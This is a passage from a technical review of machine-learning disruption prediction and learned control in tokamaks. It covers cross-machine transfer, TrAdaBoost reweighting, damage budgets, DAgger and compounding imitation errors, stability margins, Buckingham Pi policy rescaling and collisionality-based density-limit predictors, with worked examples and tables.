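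The group also found that matching operating parameters between tokamaks, especially the edge safety factor and poloidal beta, strongly improved accuracy across machines. Both parameters are dimensionless, so they can take the same value in machines of very different size. For a developer, a small set of another machine's discharges with matching parameters may therefore be more useful than that machine's whole archive.

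The third finding is that, for a target machine with no high-performance data, the best training mixture the group tried combined low-performance data from the target with high-performance data from other machines. In a later review of the work, Rea and colleagues give the example of predicting disruptions in DIII-D's high-performance regime. The candidate training sets include DIII-D's low-performance discharges alone, and the same discharges with EAST's high-performance ones added.

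The 2020 results suggest that this mixture works because the predictor learns from the target machine's low-performance discharges what that machine's signals look like when the plasma is safe, and the other machines' discharges provide examples of high-performance disruptions. One could test this explanation by adding only the disruptive high-performance discharges from EAST, then only the safe ones, and comparing the gains. If the explanation is right, most of the gain should come from the disruptive ones.

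The recipe was the best of those available, but that does not mean it is good enough to protect a reactor. It also requires another machine that has already reached a comparable regime. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend running the standard scenarios planned for future tokamaks on existing machines to collect more relevant disruptions. This would shift some of the damage to machines that can better withstand it.

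### Reweighting old discharges on HL-2A

In *Transfer Today's Disruption Prediction Model to Future Tokamaks*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2022) reported an early attempt to transfer a model from low to high performance, one of four transfer experiments with varying success. Developers can also keep all the low-performance data and change how much each example counts, which researchers tried in 2024 on HL-2A, the predecessor of HL-3.

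They found that some input features had contradictory effects in the two regimes, so the same value could indicate danger in one and safety in the other. This is a partial form of the reversal in case (c) of the previous section. Ordinary importance weighting ignores the labels, so an old example with a common input but a misleading label would still get a large weight.

The HL-2A researchers used TrAdaBoost, an algorithm that also takes the labels into account. It needs many labelled examples from the source, here the low-performance regime, and a few from the target. Its standard form trains a series of models:

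1. Give every source and target example a starting weight.
2. Train a model on all the examples together, counting each in proportion to its weight.
3. Measure the model's weighted error ε on the target examples only. The method requires ε to be below 50%.
4. Multiply the weight of each *target* example that the model got wrong by (1 − ε)/ε, so that the next model concentrates on it.
5. Multiply the weight of each *source* example that the model got wrong by β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln n / N)), where n is the number of source examples and N the number of rounds. This reduces its influence.
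6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for N rounds, then let the models from the second half of the rounds vote, with more accurate models counting for more.

Steps 4 and 5 treat errors differently. A misclassified target example gains weight because the model still has something to learn about the new regime, while a misclassified source example loses weight because it may reflect a rule that no longer holds. Suppose there are 1,000 source examples and 20 rounds, and a model has an error of 20% on the target. The weight of each misclassified target example is multiplied by 4, and the weight of each misclassified source example by about 0.55. A source example that five successive models get wrong keeps only about 5% of its original weight.

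When the target data include only a handful of high-performance disruptions, one mislabelled discharge can strongly affect the algorithm's weights. The algorithm also can't distinguish an obsolete source example from a difficult one, so it may discard rare failures that still matter. If a signal's meaning had reversed completely, the first model could get more than half the target examples wrong, which step 3 does not allow. Giving the target examples larger starting weights can avoid this.

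On HL-2A, the method raised the true positive rate at high performance from 76% to 95%, with a false positive rate of 23%, using mostly existing data from the machine. Both rates still fall short of the goal for ITER, which Sabbagh gives as an accuracy of at least 98% with few false positives.

The false positive rate is the more serious problem. The next table extends the earlier calculation for JET's APODIS to other predictors, again with 10 disruptions in 1,000 discharges. One row uses a J-TEXT predictor, trained on thousands of discharges, that Shen describes in *Predicting disruption in future tokamaks with fewer data by more physics-guided*. Another uses Sabbagh's results for DECAF, which tracks the chain of physical events leading to a disruption.

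| Predictor | True positive rate | False positive rate | Disruptions caught (of 10) | False alarms (of 990) | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HL-2A, reweighted | 95% | 23% | 9.5 | 228 | 4% |
| DECAF | 91% | 9% | 9.1 | 89 | 9% |
| J-TEXT, ample data | 97.3% | 5.45% | 9.7 | 54 | 15% |
| APODIS on JET | 98% | 2% | 9.8 | 20 | 33% |

The rows come from different machines and test conditions, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. The HL-2A predictor would stop 24 healthy discharges for every disruption it caught. That might be acceptable if an unmitigated disruption were more than 24 times as harmful as a needless shutdown, which is plausible on a machine such as ITER. Even then, the operator would lose almost a quarter of healthy discharges.

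The same predictor would look much better on an experimental machine where half the discharges disrupted. In 1,000 discharges, it would raise 475 correct alarms and 115 false ones, so about four in five alarms would be correct.

### Budgeting for damage

True and false positive rates count every disruption equally, although some do far more damage than others. In *Disruption prediction for future tokamak reactors from different perspectives*, Zheng, Ai and colleagues propose scoring each disruption by how much of a machine's "disruption budget" it uses. They reason that a future reactor may suffer catastrophic damage from one unmitigated high-performance disruption with runaway electrons, but can tolerate some milder ones. Its operators could therefore plan discharges that yield enough disruptions to train a predictor while keeping the total damage within a safe limit.

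The score of a disrupted discharge is the sum of four terms, for plasma current, magnetic field, thermal energy and the speed of the current quench. Each term is the number of standard deviations by which the value exceeds the lowest in the data. For example, a disruption with a current 2 standard deviations above the minimum, a field 1 above, a thermal energy 1.5 above and a quench speed 0.5 above would score 5. Before a discharge takes place, its potential score includes only the current and field terms, because the other two depend on how the disruption unfolds.

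Zheng and colleagues sorted archived discharges into five classes by plasma current. They put every discharge from the two lowest classes into training and set the cost of those discharges to zero. They split classes 3 and 4 into 80% for training and 20% for testing. They trained on only ten discharges from class 5, the highest, and kept most of that class for testing. This imitates a machine that can tolerate very few failures at full current.

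Adding ten low-cost discharges from class 5 to a training set of classes 2, 3 and 4 lowered the model's damage cost on the class 5 test set, and on class 3 as well. Damage cost is the total score of the disruptions a model misses, as a share of the whole test set's score.

They then removed the costliest discharges from class 3 or class 4 of the training set. They did this because such discharges are expensive to collect and because too many such extreme cases may make a model generalise worse. The table shows the results for class 5.

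| Removed from training | AUC | Damage cost of missed disruptions | Total score of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 from class 4 | 0.94 | 0.023 | 1,415 |
| 35 from class 4 | 0.97 | 0.035 | 1,196 |
| 15 from class 3 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 1,583 |
| 25 from class 3 | 0.91 | 0.043 | 1,502 |
| 30 from class 3 | 0.92 | 0.051 | 1,469 |

The model with the best AUC, 0.97, had a damage cost about 50% higher than the model with an AUC of 0.94. This can happen because the AUC covers every threshold and treats all disruptions alike, while the damage cost depends on which disruptions a model misses at one threshold. Suppose a test set contains eight mild disruptions that score 4 each and two severe ones that score 9 each, for a total of 50. Missing one severe disruption gives a damage cost of 9/50, or 18%, while missing two mild ones gives 8/50, or 16%.

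The damage cost is a seriously flawed measure of quality because it does not penalise false alarms. A predictor that raised an alarm on every discharge would get a perfect score of zero. The model with an AUC of 0.94 may have a lower damage cost because it detects severe disruptions better, or because it raises more alarms. Comparing the models at the same false positive rate would distinguish these explanations.

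The differences may also be partly chance. In one of the researchers' examples, a model misses four disruptions in class 5. With so few misses, one or two more could change the order of the table. The AUC also changes irregularly as more discharges are removed from class 3, falling from 0.95 to 0.91 and then rising to 0.92.

An operator with a fixed budget would need to count the cost of training as well as the damage cost in testing, and this could reverse the ranking. The 0.97 model's training set scored 218 points less than the 0.94 model's, but the 0.97 model's damage cost in testing was higher by 0.012 of the test set's total score. The 0.94 model would therefore have the lower combined cost only if the test set's total score exceeded about 18,000 points, nearly 13 times the score of the 0.94 model's training set.

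The scoring formula may also understate the damage at high current, because its current term rises in proportion to the current, while the magnetic energy released rises with the square of the current. A budget for a real reactor would have to be based on measured or simulated damage to its components.

### How far the archives can stand in for a new machine

All these studies are retrospective. The researchers took archives from machines that had already run high-performance discharges, and withheld some of the data to imitate a machine that had not yet run any. This is a reasonable way to compare training sets, but the researchers' knowledge of the later data can influence the method.

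For their hybrid predictor, Zhu and colleagues rescaled each signal by its mean and standard deviation over a machine's entire dataset, which worked slightly better than a common scale for all machines. A new machine has no such dataset, and estimates from its first, low-performance discharges could be badly wrong for later ones. The group also chose the softened label values separately for each target machine, but a new machine would have few failures to base that choice on.

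No public benchmark yet tests how well disruption predictors trained on low-performance discharges work on high-performance ones. *Time Series Viewmakers for Robust Disruption Prediction* (2024) describes *DisruptionBench* as the first benchmark for how well disruption predictors generalise across tokamaks. It contains about 30,000 discharges from C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST, treats one of the three tokamaks as the new machine, and tests only on that machine's discharges. A similar benchmark for performance regimes would withhold a machine's most demanding discharges and fix every setting before the test.

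The step up to ITER's performance will also be much larger than any in these archives. ITER's maximum current is nearly nine times the top of HL-3's range, so its plasma would carry about 78 times as much magnetic energy, even before allowing for its greater size. None of these archives contains a burning plasma, which is heated mainly by its own fusion reactions. The best recipe from 2021 requires high-performance data from other machines, and no machine can yet supply such data for a burning plasma. Zhu and colleagues argue that C-Mod, DIII-D and EAST together cover a substantial part of ITER's features, but accept that no existing machine fully represents it.

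If a predictor fails on a modest step up in performance within one machine, there is little reason to trust it on a much larger step. A remedy that works on the modest step may still fail on the larger one, where new causes of disruption can appear. The evidence that low-performance training is inadequate is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular mixture or weighting of old data will be enough.

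Replaying old discharges also leaves out the effect of the predictor's own alarms, because the recorded plasma behaves the same way whatever score the model gives it. On a live machine, an alarm ends the discharge, and a learned controller would have been changing the plasma long before the alarm.

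## How feedback enlarges the shift

A learned controller's actions affect which states it meets next, so its errors can compound. If a small error carries the machine into states that were rare in the training data, the controller is likely to make a larger error there and carry the machine further from that data. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, call this policy-induced shift, where a policy is any rule that turns measurements into actions. They distinguish it from the shift caused by disturbances or by an inaccurate model of the machine, which would occur even if the policy copied its teacher perfectly.

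### One rule in two regimes

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. Take a plant with a single state x, its distance from the target. At each step the controller applies an action u, and the next state is

x' = x + bu

where b is the strength of the actuator. Suppose the controller has learned the rule u = −1.6x from data collected at b = 0.5. Substituting the rule into the equation gives

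x' = (1 − 1.6b)x

At b = 0.5 the factor is 0.2, so each step removes 80% of the error. At b = 1.5 the factor is −1.4, so the state overshoots the target and ends up 40% further away on the other side. An error of 0.1 becomes −0.14, then 0.196, and after seven steps its size exceeds 1. If the training data contained no states beyond 1, the controller is then also extrapolating.

Such a change in b is realistic. The force on an aircraft's control surface grows with the square of the airspeed, so flying 73% faster triples the force.

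The rule is the same in both regimes, and testing it on recorded data would reveal no fault. If the expert who supplied the data also used u = −1.6x, the learned rule matches the expert exactly in every state. The fault appears only when the rule controls the new plant. More samples of x from the old regime would not help, because they contain no information about the new value of b.

### Compounding errors

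Feedback can also magnify errors when the plant stays the same. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studies policies trained to copy an expert's actions. If a policy errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and each of the T steps in a run carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε.

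The square arises because one mistake can take the policy into states the expert never visited, where it may err at every remaining step. There are T chances to make the first mistake, and on average about half the run is left when it happens. For example, a policy that errs once in 10,000 decisions would average 0.1 mistakes in a run of 1,000 steps if its errors did not compound. If the first mistake led to a mistake at every later step, the average would be about 50. Ross and colleagues' bound is 100, and doubling the length of the run would quadruple it.

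Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's corrections in the states that the learner itself reaches:

1. Record the expert controlling the machine, and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let the current policy control the machine, either alone or taking turns with the expert.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each state the machine visited.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy.
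5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The extra cost is then at most cTε plus a constant, so the bound grows linearly with T. Here ε is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected, and c is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. The result requires roughly cT rounds of collection and a training method whose average error approaches that of the best single policy. It also requires an expert who can recover from the learner's mistakes, because otherwise c can grow with T, which makes the bound quadratic again. A tokamak at high performance may well fail this last condition, because no expert can save the discharge once a disruption has begun, and a single wrong action can therefore lose all the remaining steps.

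Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. A policy trained only on a human's laps did not improve when given more of them, because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, which added one lap of training data per round, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds.

*Agile Autonomous Driving using End-to-End Deep Imitation Learning* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar comparison using a real one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track. The expert was a planning program with accurate position sensors, and the learner had only a camera and wheel-speed sensors. Each row of the table averages three attempts at a one-minute run.

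| Training data | Samples | Average speed | Share of run completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's driving only | 3,000 | 4.97 m/s | 100% |
| Expert's driving only | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 51% |
| Expert's driving only | 9,000 | 5.79 m/s | 53% |
| Expert's driving only | 12,000 | 5.95 m/s | 69% |
| DAgger, one round | 6,000 | 6.02 m/s | 100% |
| DAgger, two rounds | 9,000 | 5.89 m/s | 100% |
| DAgger, three rounds | 12,000 | 6.07 m/s | 100% |

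With the same amount of data and about the same speed, only the DAgger policies finished every run. The slow policy in the first row also finished, which suggests that a lower speed leaves more room for error. But it copied the expert's steering more closely than the other policies trained only on the expert's driving, so speed may not be the whole explanation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) cautions that experiments favouring methods like DAgger typically don't isolate the effect of the loss function used in training.

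The quadratic bound can also underestimate the error on physical machines. It assumes that the learner usually picks the expert's exact action, which is possible when choosing between a few buttons but not when setting a continuous voltage. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially, even on a plant that is stable without any control. In the paper's construction, the error grows by at least 5% per step until it levels off. At 5% per step, it would grow about 130-fold in 100 steps.

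### Why corrections are dangerous to collect at high performance

DAgger works by letting a partly trained policy make mistakes on the real machine. Pan and colleagues could take this risk because they had lined the track with soft tubes and could stop the car remotely when it was about to crash. They still warn that one bad decision could mean weeks of repairs. A tokamak operator has nothing like the soft tubes to limit the damage from a mistake at full current.

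The expert's corrections may also be poor. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that human experts rely on feeling the machine respond. If the learner's actions replace theirs, the controls seem to lag, and the experts may overcorrect. Switching between two policies can also destabilise a machine that either one would keep stable alone. In the paper's variant of DAgger, the human takes over when the situation looks unsafe and keeps control until the machine has recovered, and only these recoveries become new training data. The paper acknowledges that this is unsuitable where a human can't recognise danger and react quickly. A thermal quench is far too fast for a human to react to, so an operator would have to intervene well before it.

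A program could give corrections faster, as one did for Pan and colleagues' car. That program planned with a model of the car learned from 30 minutes of driving data. An equivalent program for a tokamak would need a model that is accurate at high performance, but the lack of data from that regime is the original problem.

A safer method keeps the expert in control throughout. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add small random disturbances to the expert's actions in some training runs and record the action the expert intended, so the learner sees how the expert recovers from small errors. They prove that this keeps the error from growing exponentially if the plant and the expert's policy are smooth and the expert keeps the plant stable. In a simulated running robot, large enough disturbances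 helped about as much as more elaborate iterative methods.

However, a policy trained with either method still needs data from the new regime. In the loop example, random disturbances at b = 0.5 would only produce more examples of u = −1.6x, and the rule would still fail at b = 1.5. Corrections collected at low performance teach a policy to recover from its own errors there, but they do not show how the plant responds at high performance.

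### A network trained offline and placed in the loop

Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, examined neural networks trained on recorded data and then used in a control loop with their parameters frozen. The analysis follows how an error in those parameters moves the machine's state. Write S for the sensitivity of the state to the parameters. At each step,

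S' = ΦS + Λ

where Φ describes how the controlled machine carries a small deviation forward, and Λ is the new deviation that the parameters cause through the control action. If the loop is stable, the state settles at a distance of about (1 − Φ)⁻¹Λ times the parameter error from where it should be. With one state and Φ = 0.2, the loop multiplies the direct effect of the error by 1.25. With Φ = 0.9 it multiplies it by 10, and with Φ = 0.99 by 100. The same flaw in a network therefore does more harm in a regime where the machine corrects deviations slowly.

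Lippi calls the resulting loss of performance the action error. Near the best operating point, it grows with the square of the displacement. This relationship holds only for small displacements, and a displacement may cause no loss in a direction where performance is flat.

Lippi tested the idea on a simulated Duffing oscillator, a system with a stiffness term that grows with the cube of the displacement:

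x' = 1.05x + 0.15x³ + u + noise

To collect 150 training samples, a conventional feedback controller made the system follow a sine wave of amplitude 0.3. At that amplitude the cubic term was at most 0.004, about a sixth of the noise's standard deviation, so the network had almost no chance of learning it. The system then had to follow a much larger wave, with the network's correction added to the conventional controller's output.

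With the network frozen, 64 of 100 runs diverged. In the other 36, the mean squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the conventional controller alone, so counting only those runs would make the network look helpful.

Lippi's remedy is to keep the fast conventional controller running to hold the system stable while the network continues to learn slowly, with a cap on the size of each update. In the same 36 cases, this reduced the error to 0.004. A network that learned too slowly had an average error of 0.71, worse than having no network. One that learned fast without the cap had an error of 19 because it reacted to every passing disturbance. The fast version changed both the learning rate and the cap, so it's unclear from this test which mattered more. The theory gives a safe upper limit on the learning rate, but computing it during operation is impractical, so the cap serves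 as a rule-of-thumb substitute.

A classical adaptive controller with no neural network stayed stable and had an error of 0.006. Adaptation seems to explain most of the improvement, and the network adds little in this example. Lippi also tried a method that removes the bias caused by collecting data while another controller is active. The model still had an error of 0.21 once frozen, so this bias was not the main problem.

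Lippi concludes that deploying a frozen network shifts the states enough to cause the failure. But the test both put the network in the loop and enlarged the movement. Running the frozen network on the original small wave would separate these effects. If it worked well there, the larger movement would be the main cause of the failure. The system also has only one state, and Lippi did not test the method on hardware.

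### The stability margin

Feedback is meant to correct errors, including errors in the model, and in the loop example it does so to some extent. The learned rule works at b = 0.5 and also tolerates a much stronger actuator, as the next table shows for an initial error of 1.

| Actuator strength b | Factor per step | Size of error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0000001 |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | 0.006 |
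| 1.2 | −0.92 | 0.43 |
| 1.25 | −1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −1.4 | 29 |

Feedback corrects the model's error for any b between 0 and 1.25, which is the rule's stability margin. Outside this range, the same feedback amplifies errors, as it does when b changes to 1.5.

Delay also reduces the margin. If the controller acts on a measurement that is one step old, the limit falls from 1.25 to 0.625. A plant that changes faster at high performance has the same problem even if its sensors and computers are no slower, because it changes more during the same delay.

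Lippi's oscillator lost its stability margin because its movements were large. With the cubic term, small deviations from a state x grow by a factor of 1.05 + 0.45x² without control. The conventional controller can stabilise a factor of up to 1.6, so it stops correcting small deviations once the state is more than about 1.1 from the centre. The sensitivity argument assumes a stable loop, so it doesn't apply beyond that distance.

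A designer can widen the margin by making the controller gentler. The rule u = −x halves the error at each step at both b = 0.5 and b = 1.5, and stays stable up to b = 2. However, it responds more slowly in the original regime, where the first rule removed 80% of the error at each step. The designer also needs some idea of how large b might become to choose the gentler rule. A controller that estimates b as it runs could avoid part of this compromise.

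It may be impossible to tell from the data which rule is safe. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed two plants, each stable without control and under its own expert's policy, but unstable under the other expert's policy. The demonstrations look the same for both plants, so a smooth policy that copies them closely must fail on at least one. In simulations based on this construction, a standard imitation policy's error on held-out data fell during training while its error in operation rose. Even random actions did better than the learned policies. Low-performance data could similarly fail to distinguish between two possible high-performance plants.

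Conversely, they proved that if the learned policy keeps the actual plant stable in their strong sense, so that the effects of disturbances die away exponentially, its extra cost is at most a fixed multiple of its imitation error, however long the run. The important test is therefore whether the policy is stable on the new plant, which cannot be determined from its accuracy on old data.

Operators can partly check for a shrinking margin without causing a failure. If they raise performance gradually and apply a slight disturbance at each level, oscillations should take longer to die away as the margin shrinks. In the table, the error shrinks by 40% per step at b = 1.0 but by only 8% at b = 1.2. The check works only if the plant changes gradually. If a controller's margin fell as suddenly as the predictor's accuracy did on HL-3 when stored energy rose, tests just below the drop would give little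 warning.

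## Matching dimensionless parameters across regimes and machines

The control rule u = −1.6x from the loop example worked at an actuator strength of b = 0.5 and failed at b = 1.5. An engineer who knows the new strength can adjust the rule without retraining. At b = 0.5, the rule is equivalent to bu = −0.8x, which specifies the actuator's effect on the machine rather than the command to send. Producing the same effect at b = 1.5 requires u = −0.53x, and each step again removes 80% of the error.

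The repair works because bu/x is dimensionless and its best value is the same in both regimes. Parameter alignment applies this idea to whole machines by finding dimensionless ratios that describe how a machine behaves regardless of its size or strength, and matching their values between source and target.

### The Pi theorem

The laws of physics do not depend on the choice of units. The Buckingham Pi theorem, published in 1914, uses this fact to rewrite a relation between n physical quantities, usually as a relation between n − d dimensionless ratios, where d is the number of independent dimensions involved, such as mass, length and time. Two systems with equal ratios behave identically once their lengths, times and forces have been rescaled. Engineers rely on this property, called dynamic similarity, when they test a scale model in a wind tunnel.

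A motor-driven pendulum shows how the quantities drop out. Let θ be its angle from upright, m its mass, l its length, g the acceleration of gravity and τ the motor's torque. Its equation of motion is

ml²θ̈ − mgl sin θ = τ

Dividing by mgl, and measuring time in units of √(l/g), gives

θ̈ − sin θ = τ/(mgl)

Mass and length now appear only in the torque ratio on the right. Two pendulums of different mass and length therefore follow the same path if their motors apply the same torque relative to the torque from gravity, although the longer one moves more slowly.

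The motor's maximum torque also matters. If it is well below mgl, the motor cannot lift the pendulum directly and has to swing it back and forth to build up energy. Two pendulums need the same strategy only if the ratio of maximum torque to mgl is the same for both.

### Rescaling a learned controller

Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, proved that when all the ratios describing the machine and its task are equal, the best policy for one machine is also the best for the other, apart from scaling. The transfer has three steps:

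1. Convert the target machine's measurements into the values the source machine would show in the corresponding state.
2. Feed these values to the source policy, which stays unchanged.
3. Convert the policy's action back to the target's scale.

The proof makes no assumption about the form of the policy, so it covers neural networks and lookup tables as well as formulas. For the pendulum, with 0 marking the source and t the target, the rule is

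τ = (m_t g_t l_t / m_0 g_0 l_0) · π(θ, θ̇ √(l_t g_0 / l_0 g_t))

where π is the source policy. Angles need no conversion because they have no units.

Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025) tried the rule on a real pendulum in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*. They trained a neural network in simulation for one pendulum, then changed the real one by adding metal plates, sliding the weight along the arm and limiting the motor in software. Three combinations of these changes had almost the same torque ratio.

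| Pendulum | Mass | Length | Maximum torque | mgl | Maximum torque / mgl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.74 kg | 0.31 m | 0.93 N m | 2.25 N m | 0.413 |
| Original | 1.07 kg | 0.37 m | 1.6 N m | 3.88 N m | 0.412 |
| Heavy | 1.73 kg | 0.44 m | 3.1 N m | 7.47 N m | 0.415 |

Suppose the heavy pendulum is turning at 2 radians per second. The rule multiplies this by √(0.44/0.37), so the network receives 2.18. If the network outputs 1.2 newton metres, the rule multiplies that by 7.47/3.88, and the motor applies 2.31. Without scaling, the motor would never apply more than 1.6 newton metres, which is 21% of the heavy pendulum's mgl instead of the 41% the network was trained to use.

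The scaled network earned a high reward on more of the real pendulums than the unscaled network did, across three masses, three lengths and three torque limits. In simulation, Pascoa and colleagues varied mass and length from a tenth to ten times the original. The scaled policy did as well on every similar pendulum as the original policy did on the original pendulum.

### When the ratios differ

The guarantee no longer holds if any ratio differs, but some differences are harmless. In the simulated tests, a stronger motor did not hurt either policy, because neither used the extra torque. With a weaker motor, the scaled policy was no longer optimal, though it still outperformed the unscaled one.

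Girard explains the harmless cases by dividing problems into regimes where one of the ratios stops mattering. If the controller's objective penalises large torques heavily, the best policy never approaches the motor's torque limit, so the limit need not match. The penalty need not match if the limit is very tight, because the best policy then almost always uses full torque in one direction or the other. Similarly, engineers can generally ignore the compression of air below about 0.3 times the speed of sound. A controller can therefore transfer between two machines despite a mismatch in one ratio if both machines are in a regime where that ratio doesn't matter.

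The third test by Pascoa and colleagues used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot. They halved and doubled its mass and leg length, and separately changed its body length. The scaling rule was based on mass, leg length and gravity, so it could not correct for changes in body length. The scaled policy still performed well on more robots than the unscaled one did. Lengthening the body did less harm than shortening it, because a longer body made the robot less likely to flip over.

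Matching parameters was easier in these simulations than it would be on hardware. When the mass and leg length changed, the simulator also rescaled the stiffness and damping of the joints and the inertia of the motors to keep their ratios constant, whereas someone building a real robot has to use the parts available. Pascoa and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers tuned a controller on a small remote-controlled car and moved it to a simulated full-size vehicle. The controller mostly worked but needed more tuning, probably because some parameters of the small car could not be matched exactly.

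Raising performance on a single machine often changes a dimensionless ratio as well as the scale. For example, adding weight to a pendulum without fitting a stronger motor lowers its torque ratio. In Lippi's oscillator, the cubic term is 1.4% as large as the displacement at 0.3 from the centre, and 18% as large at 1.1. Because this percentage is dimensionless, converting units could not have made the policy's small training movements equivalent to the large ones.

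### The plasma's ratios

A disruption predictor needs only the first of Girard's three steps, because a risk score has no units to convert back. Developers can therefore apply the idea by choosing dimensionless inputs. Four are especially common:

| Parameter | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Safety factor, q | (2πa²B / μ₀RI) · (1 + κ²)/2 | Trips a field line makes the long way round the ring for each trip the short way |
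| Normalised pressure, β | p / (B²/2μ₀) | Plasma pressure relative to magnetic pressure |
| Greenwald fraction | n / n_G, where n_G = I/(πa²) | Density relative to an empirical ceiling |
| Collisionality, ν* | νqR / (vε^{3/2}) | How often particles collide in the time they take to complete a typical orbit |

Here R is the distance from the centre of the ring to the middle of the plasma, a is half the plasma's width, ε is a/R, and κ is the plasma's height divided by its width. B is the magnetic field, I the plasma current, p the pressure, n the density, ν the collision frequency, v the particles' typical thermal speed, and μ₀ the magnetic permeability of empty space. Collisionality is proportional to density, and it falls with the square of temperature because fast particles are harder to deflect.

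Liu and colleagues give typical operating values for EAST and J-TEXT, which are enough to compare the two machines. The table uses κ = 1 (a circular plasma) for both, as their formula does.

| | EAST | J-TEXT |
|---|---|---|
| R | 1.85 m | 1.05 m |
| a | 0.45 m | 0.25 m |
| Plasma current | 450 kA | 200 kA |
| Magnetic field | 1.5 T | 2.0 T |
| Safety factor | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Greenwald density, n_G | 0.71 × 10²⁰ m⁻³ | 1.02 × 10²⁰ m⁻³ |
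| Greenwald fraction at 0.5 × 10²⁰ m⁻³ | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The same density is much closer to the Greenwald limit on EAST than on J-TEXT. A predictor trained on raw densities from J-TEXT would therefore underestimate the danger on EAST, while one trained on the Greenwald fraction would at least have inputs that are comparable between the two machines.

Such comparisons are sensitive to plasma shape, as the safety factors show. EAST's plasma is taller than it is wide, so the circular formula gives too low a value. An elongation of 1.5 would raise EAST's safety factor from 1.8 to almost 3.0, the same as J-TEXT's, so the two machines may appear mismatched only because the formula leaves out elongation.

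The Greenwald fraction is also not a true dimensionless ratio. It divides the plasma's density by a limit calculated as current divided by area, which does not have the units of density, so the formula works only with current in millions of amperes, length in metres and density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre. The Pi theorem therefore does not imply that two plasmas with the same Greenwald fraction will behave alike.

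### A better measure of the density limit

Fusion power rises with the square of density, so operators want plasmas as dense as possible. But when the density gets too high, the edge of the plasma suddenly cools. A plasma in H-mode then drops back to L-mode. In L-mode, the current contracts from the cold edge into the core until the plasma becomes unstable and disrupts. The Greenwald limit is the usual rule of thumb for when this will happen, but actual limits can differ from it by 50% or more.

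Maris, Rea and colleagues (2024), in *Correlation of the L-mode density limit with edge collisionality*, looked for a better predictor of this limit. Their main dataset contained 153 discharges that reached the limit and 3,369 stable ones, from C-Mod, DIII-D, the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade and TCV. For each discharge, they used the density and temperature near the plasma's edge to calculate dimensionless inputs.

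They then trained several models, including a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that best separates two classes. With the inputs on a logarithmic scale, such a boundary becomes a simple power law. The model needed only two inputs:

ν* limit ∝ β^(−0.41)

The risk measure is the product ν*β^0.41, where ν* is the collisionality and β is the normalised pressure at the edge, and an alarm sounds when it passes a threshold. Doubling β therefore lowers the tolerable collisionality by about a quarter. The table compares this measure with other predictors on discharges held back from training. For the last column, Maris and colleagues set each alarm to catch 95% of the density limits.

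| Predictor | AUC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Collisionality and pressure boundary | 0.996 | 2.3% |
| Neural network, dimensionless inputs | 0.994 | 2.7% |
| Random forest, dimensionless inputs | 0.995 | 3.0% |
| Linear regression, dimensionless inputs | 0.984 | 6.6% |
| Greenwald fraction | 0.971 | 13.9% |
| Greenwald fraction, edge density only | 0.888 | 43.3% |

The two-input formula produced about a sixth as many false alarms as the Greenwald fraction and did as well as the neural network. Linear regression did worse because it was fitted only to the moments before a failure, whereas the support vector machine was also trained on stable plasmas.

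The test discharges came from the same four machines as the training data, so an operator cannot assume the 2.3% false positive rate will hold on a fifth. C-Mod and DIII-D supplied most of the stable discharges, so the rate mainly reflects those two machines. On C-Mod, the most common false alarms came when a weakly heated plasma briefly entered H-mode. Maris and colleagues suggest that H-mode changes how their edge measurements relate to conditions at the plasma's outer boundary. If so, the same computed ratio means something different in the two regimes.

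### Adding H-mode

*Collisionality scaling of the tokamak density limit* (Maris, Rea and colleagues, 2026) combined both regimes in a larger dataset that added JET and contained 243 density limits in L-mode, 82 in H-mode and 4,359 stable discharges. The study used the model to select inputs one at a time. Collisionality came first, followed by normalised pressure, which raised the AUC to 0.956, and the safety factor, which raised it to 0.962. Adding more inputs, including two related to radiation, brought no further improvement.

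These three parameters also appear in a theory of edge turbulence, which predicts that heat escapes much faster once the product ν*βq passes a threshold. Maris and colleagues tested this product without fitting its exponents and obtained an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.918 for the Greenwald fraction. The L-mode and H-mode failures formed one continuous band, although the theory was proposed for L-mode.

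The advantage over the Greenwald fraction was smaller than before. With the alarm set to catch 95% of density limits, the false positive rate was 16.6%, compared with 27.0% for the Greenwald fraction. With it set to catch 90%, the rates were 8.6% and 22.2%. The new study used a different formula and different discharges, so the rise from 2.3% to 16.6% cannot be attributed to H-mode alone. But Maris and colleagues found that the remaining errors were concentrated in H-mode, and Rea reports that in a related study false alarms fell fourfold in L-mode but only twofold in H-mode. At a false positive rate of 16.6%, the alarm would stop a sixth of healthy discharges to guard against a single type of failure.

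The choice of ratio matters even more for ITER. For machines of the same shape,

ν*βq ∝ (n/n_G)² / (aT)

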